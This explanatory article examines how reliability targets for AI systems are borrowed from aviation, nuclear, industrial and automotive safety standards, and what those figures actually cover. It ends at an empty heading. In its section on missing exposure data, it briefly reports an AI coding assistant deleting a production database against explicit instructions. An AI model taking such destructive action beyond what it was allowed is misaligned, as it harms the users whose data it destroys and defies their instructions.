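# Setting acceptable failure rates for AI systems by comparison with other engineered systems

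## What it means to borrow a failure rate

Airliners, nuclear reactors, railway signals and car electronics have decades of service records and numerical reliability targets, which limit how often a given kind of failure may happen. Most AI systems have neither, so engineers and policy writers who need a number for an AI system often borrow one from an older technology. It is usually a failure rate, which is the number of failures of a given kind divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of use over which those failures were counted, such as hours flown, miles driven or tasks attempted. The existing systems whose records or targets supply the borrowed number are called the reference class.

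In 2017, three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a limit on how often a self-driving car may kill someone. No self-driving fleet had yet driven enough miles to base the limit on its own record. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put human drivers at about one fatal accident per million hours and proposed one per billion hours for self-driving cars, because they thought it reasonable to assume that society would want a thousandfold improvement. In a footnote, they trace the figure to air bags and aviation standards, and remark that a billionth is the chance of a wing spontaneously coming off in mid-air. The paper gives no other derivation. The figure may still be sensible, but judging that requires knowing what it limits in an aircraft.

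### What a target contains

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for certifying large aircraft, applies the limit of one in a billion per flight hour to each catastrophic failure condition separately, rather than to crashes as a whole. A failure condition is a named effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all braking, caused by one or more failures. A failure is an event after which a part no longer works as intended. An airliner can have many catastrophic failure conditions.

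Some short summaries of the FAA's failure limit misstate it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which compares the limit with the reliability of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software), gives it as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. But the FAA distinguishes errors, such as a mechanic's slip or a design mistake, from the failures they cause. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) applies the figure to each key component. The FAA set neither of these limits, so a developer who relies on either summary will borrow the wrong one.

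An AI system's failure rate can vary by many orders of magnitude depending on how failure is defined. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) counts any deviation from expected performance as a failure. By that definition a chatbot fails whenever it gives a clumsy answer, so a target of one failure in a billion would be unattainable.

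A borrowed failure rate should also match the severity of the failure. The FAA applies its limit of one in a billion flight hours only to catastrophic conditions, which kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. Hazardous conditions may occur about once in ten million flight hours, major ones once in a hundred thousand, and minor ones, such as a little extra work for the crew, once in a thousand. The strictest limit is a million times lower than the loosest, and an AI function whose failure merely annoys its user should not be held to it. "As safe as a human driver" can also refer to different severities, though the limits are closer together. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) puts the limit for matching an average German driver at one accident per 100,000 hours, ten times Mobileye's figure for fatal accidents.

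The unit of exposure is the part of a borrowed failure rate that most easily changes unnoticed. The FAA's figure of one in a billion per flight hour is an average over the lifetime flight hours of all aircraft of a type. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies the same one-in-a-billion limit to the worst failures of a machine-learned landing system, but per approach. On a five-hour flight with one approach, that is one in five billion per flight hour, five times stricter than the original. Industrial safety engineers avoid this confusion by using separate scales for continuous and occasional use. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, which are bands of required reliability with matching development requirements (IEC, 2022). The strictest band, as *Statistical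 Challenges with Dataset Construction* tabulates it, allows one failure per hundred million hours for a function that runs continuously and one per ten thousand uses for a function that seldom has to act. Exposure also includes the number of people a failure can affect, which is a few hundred for an airliner and possibly far more for a widely used AI model.

A failure rate holds only within an operating domain, the stated conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a test fleet could accumulate miles on empty roads, where nothing challenges its driving. The resulting rate would be accurate for empty roads but might not hold in traffic.

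### Target, achieved rate and demonstrated rate

The last part of a target is the confidence required, since even a long record leaves some doubt about the true rate. Suppose a firm sets a target of at most one serious failure per 10,000 tasks for an AI agent that processes refunds. The agent fails seriously twice in its first 50,000 tasks, so its achieved rate, the rate observed in service, is 0.4 per 10,000, well below the target. But so few failures could be due to luck. An agent with a true rate of 1.26 per 10,000 would average 6.3 failures over 50,000 tasks, and about one time in twenty it would have two or fewer. At 95% confidence, the firm can therefore claim only that the true rate is below 1.26 per 10,000. This upper limit is the demonstrated rate, and it is higher than the target allows.

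If the agent carries on in the same way and has failed four times after 100,000 tasks, the achieved rate is still 0.4, while the demonstrated rate drops to about 0.92 and the firm has its evidence. (The sum assumes that failures strike independently and that the agent stays the same throughout.)

Aircraft certification handles uncertainty less formally. The FAA calls its probability figures "guidelines for acceptable risk", so the one-in-a-billion figure is not a hard statistical requirement. The agency accepts a calculated probability within a factor of three of it, and warns that meeting the guidelines provides some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough.

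### Random, systematic and common-cause failures

Engineers also distinguish failures by cause, and a failure rate means something different for each cause. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on safety at work, gives wear and tear as the standard cause of random failures, which occur at unpredictable times in identical units. The measured rate for a part such as a relay becomes stable once enough worn-out units have been counted.

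Systematic failures come from mistakes in design, software or, for AI, training. For example, a specification might overlook some combination of inputs. The *Random Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, repeats an international standard's statement that a systematic failure happens with probability 1 once its triggering conditions hold. The rate of such a failure is therefore the rate at which those conditions arise, which depends on where and how people use the system. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, can fail in this way. If low sun on a wet road makes a car's vision system miss a cyclist, the miss rate in Arizona is a poor guide to the miss rate in Norway.

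A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several supposedly independent parts together, such as the ILO Encyclopaedia's example of a power supply shared by two backup channels. Two independent channels that each fail once in a thousand uses will fail together about once in a million. If both draw on a supply that fails once in ten thousand uses, they will fail together at least that often. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Independence would be hard to show for failures across a thousand cars running the same trained model.

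These distinctions matter when borrowing a failure rate because the older numbers do not cover all causes equally. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), safety standards set numerical targets for a whole safety function but none for its software, because they treat software failures as systematic. Whether software can have a failure probability at all is an old dispute. Yet systematic faults add to the failure rate that people experience in service. In a study cited by IEC of 34 control-system incidents, more than 60% of the failures were already in the system before it entered service, and faulty specification alone accounted for 44%.

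### Predicting a rate and justifying one

People use a reference class either to predict what failure rate a new system will have or to justify the rate it is allowed to have. It is easy to cite a claim like "aircraft manage one in a billion" for one of these purposes and then use it for the other.

Using one system's failure rate to predict another's requires the two to be similar in whatever causes failures, including design, materials, upkeep and conditions of use. An insurer who prices a new model of lift from the records of older lifts is predicting, and a few years of service will show whether the insurer was right. Using the rate to justify a limit requires the systems to be similar in what is at stake, such as how bad a failure is, who bears it, whether they agreed to the risk and what they get in return. A regulator who holds the new lift to the old lifts' limit is justifying, and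 counting later breakdowns cannot settle whether that limit was right. Older lifts can serve as the reference class for both purposes, but airliners clearly cannot do so for self-driving cars, since the record of jet aircraft doesn't show how well a neural network spots a cyclist. Mobileye's one-in-a-billion figure is purely a justification, and it depends entirely on the assumption about what society will accept.

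A second case from the same field shows how an achieved rate can become a target. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) compares American roads, with 1.18 deaths per hundred million miles, with commercial aviation, which averaged 0.025 deaths per hundred million vehicle miles between 2010 and 2015. It then adopts the aviation level, rounded down to 0.02 fatal crashes, as the target for self-driving cars. The aviation figure is a rate that airlines achieved, not a limit that a regulator set, and the paper attributes their safety to crew training, supporting infrastructure and mature standards. The figure is therefore worthless for predicting the safety of cars without those things. It has some force as a justification for the target, because it shows that a large transport industry can be that safe and stay in business. However, the size of the safety gap depends on the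 unit. Aircraft are 47 times safer per mile but only about three times safer per hour of travel, assuming speeds of 500 miles an hour for aircraft and 30 for cars.

The reverse mistake is to read a target as a forecast. For example, someone might expect a component to fail once in a billion hours because its developers followed an aviation standard. The standard limits what the regulator will accept, but the component may actually fail more or less often.

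### Other ways to set a limit

Developers can also set a failure rate without borrowing one from another technology. Regulators can limit the risk that any one person may bear. In Britain, according to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, the limit for workers in large industrial plants is a one-in-a-thousand chance of death per year. Developers can also use human performance at the same task as the benchmark. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) finds this promising for many learning systems, with examples ranging from doctors' diagnoses to cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. Or they can weigh cost against benefit and stop where further safety would cost more than the harm it prevents.

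Borrowing a failure rate does not always avoid these choices. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* notes that existing standards derived their targets from minimum endogenous mortality, a rule that ties the risk a technology may add to the lowest natural death rate in the population. Anyone who borrows such a target also accepts a fixed level of tolerable risk to a person, perhaps without knowing it.

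### Why AI developers have no record of their own

A new type of airliner has no service record when it is approved, so its makers calculate how likely it is to fail. As *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes, they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of part failures that lead to one failure condition. They then enter a failure probability for each part and check that the total is within the limit. This works when the parts have known failure rates, but *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of learned components.

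That leaves counting failures in use, but AI developers mostly lack a measure of total use to divide by. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, observe that AI operators rarely record exposure, so their failure counts can't be converted into rates. Their own analysis of California road tests from December 2017 to November 2019 shows how much this matters. The state's data covered both mileage and disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode, not crashes. Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements as Zoox (224 against 58), but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times Waymo's (0.593 against 0.083).

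Nobody has published the equivalent of the mileage for AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues recount how an AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions. Without a count of sessions, we can't tell whether this happened once in a thousand sessions or once in ten million, which would call for very different responses. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives only to sort failures by cause and decline to estimate rates from them. Older industries have the same problem wherever they record accidents without hours of use. For example, the 34 control-system incidents show the share due to each cause but not the failure rate.

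Even a developer who counts everything must keep the system unchanged long enough to demonstrate its failure rate. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence supports a claim only about the exact configuration that produced it, and that changing the model, prompt or tool can invalidate that evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that confirming their one-in-a-billion rate by road testing would take about thirty billion miles, and that changing one line of planning code would mean starting again. Mishra and colleagues note that even an unchanged model can perform worse when its input data drift away from its training data. The refund agent needed 100,000 tasks to demonstrate its rate. If the firm replaces the model every 50,000 tasks and each version fails twice, the demonstrated rate stays at 1.26 per 10,000.

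## Where the best-known reliability targets come from

The one-in-a-billion limit that Mobileye took partly from aviation is the result of a short calculation that starts from accident records and relies on a guess in its last step. The well-known nuclear, industrial and automotive targets also combine records with choices, in different proportions.

### One in a billion flight hours

*CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) certification rules for large aeroplanes, calculates a limit on accidents caused by system failures from the historical accident rate. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. EASA thinks it reasonable that systems in new designs should cause serious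 accidents no more often than that, so one per ten million hours became the limit for all systems together.

Nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets that limit until engineers have analysed all its systems numerically and added up the results. To let engineers check one failure condition at a time, regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. They divided the limit of one in ten million equally among them, which gives each condition a limit of one in a billion. EASA says the regulators assumed the figure of a hundred "arbitrarily".

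The accident rate and the systems' share of it are rough estimates from the accident record. The requirement that new aircraft be no worse than old ones is a modest policy. The figure of a hundred conditions is a convention for dividing up the limit for the whole aircraft. If regulators had assumed ten conditions, the limit for each would have been one in 100 million hours, and if they had assumed a thousand, one in ten billion, but the limit for the whole aircraft would have been the same.

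The convention matters more once the limit for each condition is fixed. If an aircraft had a thousand catastrophic failure conditions, and each occurred exactly as often as the one-in-a-billion limit allows, system failures would destroy an aircraft about once per million hours, as often as all causes combined in the original record. With only ten conditions, they would do so once per 100 million hours. Both designs would meet the limit for every condition.

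Oddly, a limit that only requires new systems to be no worse than the old ones is loosest where the old ones were least reliable. If systems had caused half of the old accidents instead of a tenth, the same reasoning would have allowed new systems to cause five times as many accidents.

Even specialists can be unsure that the assumed number is 100. In a 2024 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Phil Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety, thought it might be ten and wondered whether anyone had written it down. Ladkin (2024) replied in *Difference between software reliability and astrology* with a passage from *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority published.

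Lloyd and Tye calculated how often a fleet would suffer a catastrophe if every failure condition just met the limit. A hundred conditions, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour, add up to one catastrophe per ten million hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 300,000 hours a year, so it would suffer a catastrophe about once in 33 years. Any one condition would cause a catastrophe about once in 3,300 years. They considered this close to their aim that such events should "virtually never" occur in the life of a fleet. Several modern aircraft types have fleets many times larger, so the same limit would allow catastrophes more often.

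The derivation also shows that the aviation figure comparable with Mobileye's limit on all fatal accidents depends on what the self-driving system corresponds to in an aircraft. If it corresponds to the aircraft's systems, the matching limit is one in ten million hours, a hundred times looser than Mobileye's. If it corresponds to the systems and the pilots together, the nearest figure is the historical one in a million hours, which is also the rate that Mobileye attributes to human drivers. Aviation practice therefore doesn't justify Mobileye's limit, though the company may have other good reasons for wanting a much safer car.

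### What the regulators still rely on

An appendix to the FAA's current circular gives the same history. The British aviation authority first used the approach in the 1960s, for Concorde. According to the FAA, the Concorde standard limited the combined rate of all catastrophic conditions to one in ten million hours, with no numerical limit for any single condition. The authority found it burdensome and somewhat impractical to analyse every hazard to check the total, so it assumed there were no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions. The FAA adopted the resulting figures in 1982 and has kept them.

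EASA assumes "about" a hundred failure conditions per aircraft, while the FAA assumes "no more than" a hundred. If a hundred is the maximum, an aircraft that meets the limit for each condition also meets the limit for the whole aircraft. If a hundred is only typical, some aircraft will meet every individual limit but exceed the total.

The two agencies also differ in how much they rely on the derivation. EASA keeps it in the main text as background to the limit. The FAA states that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", and says it retains them because aircraft designed under the full set of guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. That is a better argument than the original calculation because it doesn't depend on the number of conditions. But it supports the guidance as a whole, so it doesn't justify using the number alone.

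The most important of the other rules is that no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to combinations of failures. There are narrow exceptions, for instance where a failure is so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen. A clean service record does not qualify a failure for an exception. The Joint Aviation Authorities, EASA's predecessor, wrote that such experience "may be extensive, but it can never be enough" in their guidance, which they adapted from a 1988 FAA circular.

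A further rule covers latent failures, which are faults that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose a backup valve has a one-in-a-million chance of being stuck unnoticed, and the main valve fails once in a thousand flight hours. Both would then fail together exactly once in a billion flight hours. EASA would still reject the design if the backup can stay stuck for more than one flight. With the backup stuck, a main valve failure would be catastrophic, so EASA requires that the main valve fail no more than about once in 100,000 hours.

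Regulators also do not apply a numerical target where they cannot calculate a probability. They exempt evacuation equipment and emergency lighting because evacuations vary too much for anyone to assign a probability, and require particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The calculation also excludes software errors. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the FAA if relevant experience shows that the failure condition can occur.

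When the FAA revised the legal requirement in August 2024 (*System Safety Assessments*, 2024), it kept the words "extremely improbable" for catastrophic conditions and left the one-in-a-billion figure to the guidance.

### The American nuclear safety goals

Reactor regulators could not begin with an accident rate as the aviation authorities did. For decades they assumed the worst plausible accident and designed against it, without estimating how likely it was. As NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts, there was no method for putting numbers on the risk of an ordinary power reactor until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. (The NRC is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

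In 1973, staff of the NRC's predecessor suggested a limit of less than one serious accident per million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. They defined a serious accident as one that exposed people to more radiation than the siting rules allowed. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that reviews the NRC's work, also proposed one per million, but for a very different kind of accident, one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

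In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and two official inquiries urged the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. The advisory committee drafted trial goals the next year, basing one of them on a comparison with coal. It used estimates that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output of a large power station. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant producing as much electricity should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths, equal to the lowest estimate for coal, with a goal of fewer than two.

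The NRC's final 1986 policy keeps that comparison in qualitative form. Its first goal is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. The second is that the risk to society should be "comparable to or less than" that of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. Members of the advisory committee had disagreed about whether the goal should say only "less than".

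The NRC judges whether plants meet these goals using two numerical limits, both based on other risks that people face. For an average person living within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The final policy set no numerical limit based on the risks of competing power sources such as coal and gas. The advisory committee had also pointed out that the cancer limit applies to individual risk and doesn't account for how many people live nearby.

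Americans at the time had roughly a 5-in-10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, so the limit for prompt deaths, set at 0.1% of that risk, was about one in two million per year. A ratio of 1% would have given one in 200,000. The argument for the stricter figure is weak. The NRC reasoned that 0.1% was low enough for people living near a plant to have no special concern, but it added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so 1% might have been acceptable too.

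Others proposed different limits for reactors. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's association, proposed a yearly risk of death of one in 100,000 for the most exposed person, about 2% of the ordinary accident risk. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute compared reactors with the normally accepted risks of routine living and arrived at an upper bound of one in 10,000, with a far stricter target for designers. The reactor company General Atomic suggested limiting accidents expected once in 10,000 reactor-years to either 100 eventual cancer deaths or 0.1. These proposals differed, even though they concerned the same kind of machine, because their proposers compared it with different things and disagreed about how much safer it should be.

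A limit set as a fraction of another risk also changes when that risk changes. If more people die on the roads, 0.1% of the accident risk becomes a larger number, and a reactor that exceeded the limit last year might meet it this year without any improvement. Whether a reactor meets the limit also depends on which people the NRC averages the risk over. An earlier version of the policy, issued in 1983, averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Most of the significant radiation exposure would fall within ten miles, so the wider circle adds many people with little risk and lowers the average.

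### The core-damage target and the record

Reactor accidents that kill members of the public are so rare that the risk of death near a reactor is almost impossible to check against experience. Core-damage accidents are easier to count, and the best-known target for them is less than one per 10,000 reactor-years. People arrived at that figure in different ways.

The advisory committee chose one in 10,000 in 1980 partly because it doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower rate with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and failures of several systems at once. It relied on containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, to provide the remaining protection. The Atomic Industrial Forum considered how often the industry could survive an accident like Three Mile Island, and wanted no more than one in several decades across the whole fleet. A fleet of 250 reactors meeting the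 target would have such an accident about every 40 years. Neither group derived the figure from a tolerable number of deaths.

The NRC included the target in its 1982 and 1983 drafts but dropped it from the final policy. It instead promised to seek reasonable assurance that severe core damage would not happen at an American plant, for reasons beyond health, including public confidence and the stability of the industry. It also asked its staff to examine a limit of one large release of radioactive material per million reactor-years.

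In 1987 the advisory committee tried to arrange these numbers in a hierarchy. It placed two limits below the one-in-a-million limit on large releases: the one-in-10,000 limit on core damage, and a requirement that containment fail to prevent a large release in fewer than one in ten such accidents. But a plant could meet both lower limits and still exceed the one above them tenfold, because one in 10,000 multiplied by one in ten is one in 100,000. In 1990 the commission agreed that such subsidiary objectives could be useful, and accepted one in 10,000 as a benchmark for judging its accident-prevention rules.

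The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the target rate, about two cores would have been damaged in that time. At least five have been: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the target rate. Counting three partial fuel melts at early power reactors, one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, raises the total to eight, or one per 2,500 reactor-years.

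The evidence that reactors have missed their target is weaker than it looks. If the true rate were one in 10,000 per reactor-year and cores failed independently, the probability of five or more failures would be about 5%. But the failures were not all independent, because one tsunami caused three of them at Fukushima. The five failures came from three accidents, and the probability of three or more accidents would be about a third even if reactors met the target exactly. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether one counts reactors or accidents, and the phrase "per reactor-year" doesn't settle which to count.

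The worldwide record also includes reactors outside the benchmark's scope. The NRC set the benchmark for American plants, and Chernobyl had a design that the NRC never licensed. American plants have had one core-damage accident in about 5,000 reactor-years since commercial operation matured, which is consistent with the benchmark and with rates several times higher or lower. Someone citing nuclear power as an example for AI developers can truthfully say that regulators aim for one in 10,000, but not that the industry has demonstrated that rate worldwide.

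### Bands for industrial and automotive electronics

IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, leaves engineers to decide how safe a factory should be. They then work out how reliable each safety function must be and use the standard to look up the corresponding safety integrity level. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once a year, and the owner and regulator will tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in 5,000 uses, which puts it in level 3.

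| Safety integrity level | Function that acts at most once a year: dangerous failures per use | Function that acts more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

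The two scales fit together because a year has 8,760 hours, which is close to 10,000. A function that acts once a year and fails once in 100 uses fails about once in 876,000 hours, near the boundary between levels 1 and 2 on either scale. The boundaries are powers of ten and are not evidence that one failure per 100 million hours is tolerable. That judgment was made by whoever set the tolerable frequency of explosions. The strict end of level 4 is also the lowest figure that the standard lets a designer claim for a single system, so one in a billion appears here again, as a limit on claims.

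ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D. Developers assign a level to each safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the steering must not turn by itself". The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter and how easily the driver could keep control. For level D, random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than once per 100 million operating hours. The limit for level C is once per 10 million hours. The same limit is only recommended for level B, and level A has none.

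These limits, like the aviation one, apply to each item on a list separately. A car with 20 safety goals at level D could meet every limit and still violate one goal or another once per five million hours. The aviation authorities derived their limit by dividing a total, but the ISO figures come with no total for the whole car, so a developer cannot recover one by multiplying a limit by the number of goals.

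Under the standard, developers can take a target from its table, from field data on similar designs that engineers already trust, or from a calculated failure rate for such designs. Two designs count as similar if they have similar functions and similar safety goals at the same level. For example, if a power steering maker's previous model had three dangerous hardware failures per billion hours, the maker could use that rate as the target for the next model. According to the standard, these figures have no absolute significance and serve to compare a new design with existing ones.

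Borrowing a target is most defensible in this case, because the old and new steering share a function, a hazard and often a supplier. However, the permission covers only random hardware failures, so a developer could use it to borrow a target for the computer that runs a learned component, but not for the component's mistakes.

### What each number covers

In the table, "record" marks figures based on accident counts, "policy" marks figures based on a decision about what failure rate to accept, and "convention" marks round numbers chosen because people needed a usable figure.

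| Figure | What it covers | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | Serious aircraft accidents from operational and airframe-related causes | Flight hour | Record, roughly estimated |
| 1 in 10 million | All serious accidents caused by an aircraft's systems | Flight hour | Policy: new designs no worse than the record |
| 1 in 1 billion | One catastrophic failure condition | Flight hour, averaged over all aircraft of a type | Convention: 100 conditions assumed |
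| 0.1% of other accident risk, about 1 in 2 million | Prompt death of an average person within a mile of a reactor | Year | Policy |
| 0.1% of other cancer risk | Fatal cancer among people within ten miles of a reactor | Year | Policy |
| 1 in 10,000 | Damage to one reactor's core | Reactor-year | Policy, shaped by what engineers could demonstrate |
| 1 in 1 million | Large release of radioactive material | Reactor-year | Policy, proposed for study in 1986 |
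| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion (IEC 61508, level 4) | Dangerous failure of one continuously used safety function | Hour | Convention |
| 1 in 100 million (ISO 26262, level D) | Violation of one safety goal by random hardware failures | Operating hour | Convention, replaceable by the record of a similar design |

Some of these figures look alike only because their units leave out how severe the failure is. One damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years is one per 88 million hours, which is almost the same as the level D limit for a car's steering electronics. But a damaged core can lead to the evacuation of a region and the loss of a power station, while a steering fault endangers the people in and around one car. An AI developer who adopted "one in 100 million hours, as in the nuclear and car industries" would be citing two regulators' numbers for accidents of very different sizes, and neither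 number came from counting how often such accidents happen.

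## Choosing the class to compare with

A driverless taxi is a car, a form of public transport, and a machine whose brakes and steering depend on electronics. Each description puts it in a different class of older systems, with its own accident rate. It is hard to decide which rate applies, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn supposed that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira suffer for it, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who move there benefit. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they don't settle whether he should go. More data of the same two kinds would not help, because neither kind separates out English people with tuberculosis.

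In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule works well for an insurer with records on millions of people, but poorly for new technology. The narrowest class for a driverless taxi is the same software in the same city on the same kinds of road, and few miles have been driven under those conditions. If the class is widened, the rule no longer gives a single answer, because "cars in Phoenix" and "vehicles that computers drive" overlap without either containing the other. Reichenbach knew of this problem and thought that only statistics on the overlap could solve it.

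*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem affects the frequency interpretation of probability and also the other main interpretations, at least those that offer any guidance on what to believe. The paper proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On that view, a taxi has one probability of crashing given that it is a car in Phoenix and another given that it is a computer-driven vehicle. It has no single probability independent of class, so a rate stated without its class is incomplete.

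Statistics can help with some choices of class. A blog post from the University of Kent describes a 2009 proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to use model-selection tools, chiefly Akaike's information criterion. Under this criterion, a model scores better for fitting the data more closely, but takes a penalty for each extra rate it estimates. Suppose taxis crash 10 times by day and 20 times by night over equal mileages. Using separate rates for day and night improves the fit by more than the penalty, so the criterion favours two classes. If there were only 15 crashes by night, it would favour one class.

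Such tools can help predict a failure rate, but they can't justify a limit on it. Even their predictions are imperfect. In an ideal class, dividing it further wouldn't change the rate, but *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data.

### One taxi, several records

Human drivers are the obvious class to compare with first. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is 33 deaths per 100 million hours of driving.

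The death rate for human drivers depends on which drivers are counted. NHTSA's state estimates run from 0.47 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A driverless taxi that matched Arizona's drivers, at 1.50, would be involved in about three times as many deaths per mile as Rhode Island's drivers. The rate also depends on who does the counting and over what period. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 1.12 for the first half. The first quarter usually has the lowest rate of the year, and the Council makes its own count, which was about a tenth higher than NHTSA's for the first half of 2025. A company would look 13% better against the Council's figure than against NHTSA's.

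Published figures for airlines come in other units. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Fatality Rates by Mode* gives road deaths per vehicle-mile but airline deaths per 100,000 flight hours. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights worldwide between 2021 and 2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) records 78.3 million flight hours and 33.1 million departures in 2025, or about 2.4 hours per flight. If the flights IATA counted had the same average length, airliners have about 7.5 fatal accidents per 100 million flight hours.

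But a fatal airline accident can kill hundreds of people. IATA reports averages of 198 deaths on board and 34.5 million flights per year over those five years, which is about 240 deaths per 100 million flight hours. Airliner accidents therefore kill seven times as many people per hour of operation as car accidents do. This ratio is of little use to a passenger, because an airliner carries many more people than a car.

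Counting passenger-miles corrects for this. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* reports 0.53 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles in the United States for cars and trucks, 0.003 for air travel and 0.01 for passenger railways in 2023, and 0.19 for transit trains such as subways in 2024. The table converts these to hourly rates by assuming a round-number speed for each mode of travel. It also includes the strictest ISO 26262 hardware limit from the previous section.

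| Record or limit | Assumed speed or duration | Rate per 100 million hours | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners worldwide, 2021–2025 | 2.4 hours a flight | 240 | Deaths on board, per aircraft-hour |
| US road vehicles, 2025 | 30 mph | 33 | All deaths, including pedestrians, per vehicle-hour |
| US cars and trucks, 2023 | 30 mph | 16 | Occupants' deaths, per person-hour |
| Airliners worldwide, 2021–2025 | 2.4 hours a flight | 7.5 | Fatal accidents, per aircraft-hour |
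| US transit trains, 2024 | 20 mph | 3.8 | Passengers' deaths, per person-hour |
| US air travel, 2023 | 500 mph | 1.5 | Passengers' deaths, per person-hour |
| ISO 26262, level D | None | 1 | Hardware violations of one safety goal, per operating hour |
| US passenger railways, 2023 | 50 mph | 0.5 | Passengers' deaths, per person-hour |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nearly 500. Much of that difference arises because the rows measure different things. Among the four rows that give deaths per hour of one person's travel, the factor is about 30.

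The railways' place at the bottom depends on a single death. A second would have doubled the rate, and a year without any would have made it zero. American airlines often have years without deaths. For example, the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* records no onboard deaths on major scheduled airlines in 2024. Nobody can use a rate of zero as a target or ask for a tenfold improvement on it, so the comparison needs to cover several years.

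People buy taxi rides by the trip, so hours are not obviously the right unit for a taxi either. At 0.53 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles, a ten-mile car ride in the United States carries a risk of death of about 1 in 19 million. IATA puts the average passenger's risk of death on a flight at 0.12 in a million, or about 1 in 8 million, for the world's airlines. A thousand-mile flight at the American rate carries a risk of about 1 in 33 million. The ten-mile car ride is therefore safer than the average flight worldwide but more dangerous than the thousand-mile American flight, although American air travel is about 180 times safer per mile than American car travel.

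### Why deaths and hardware failures do not compare

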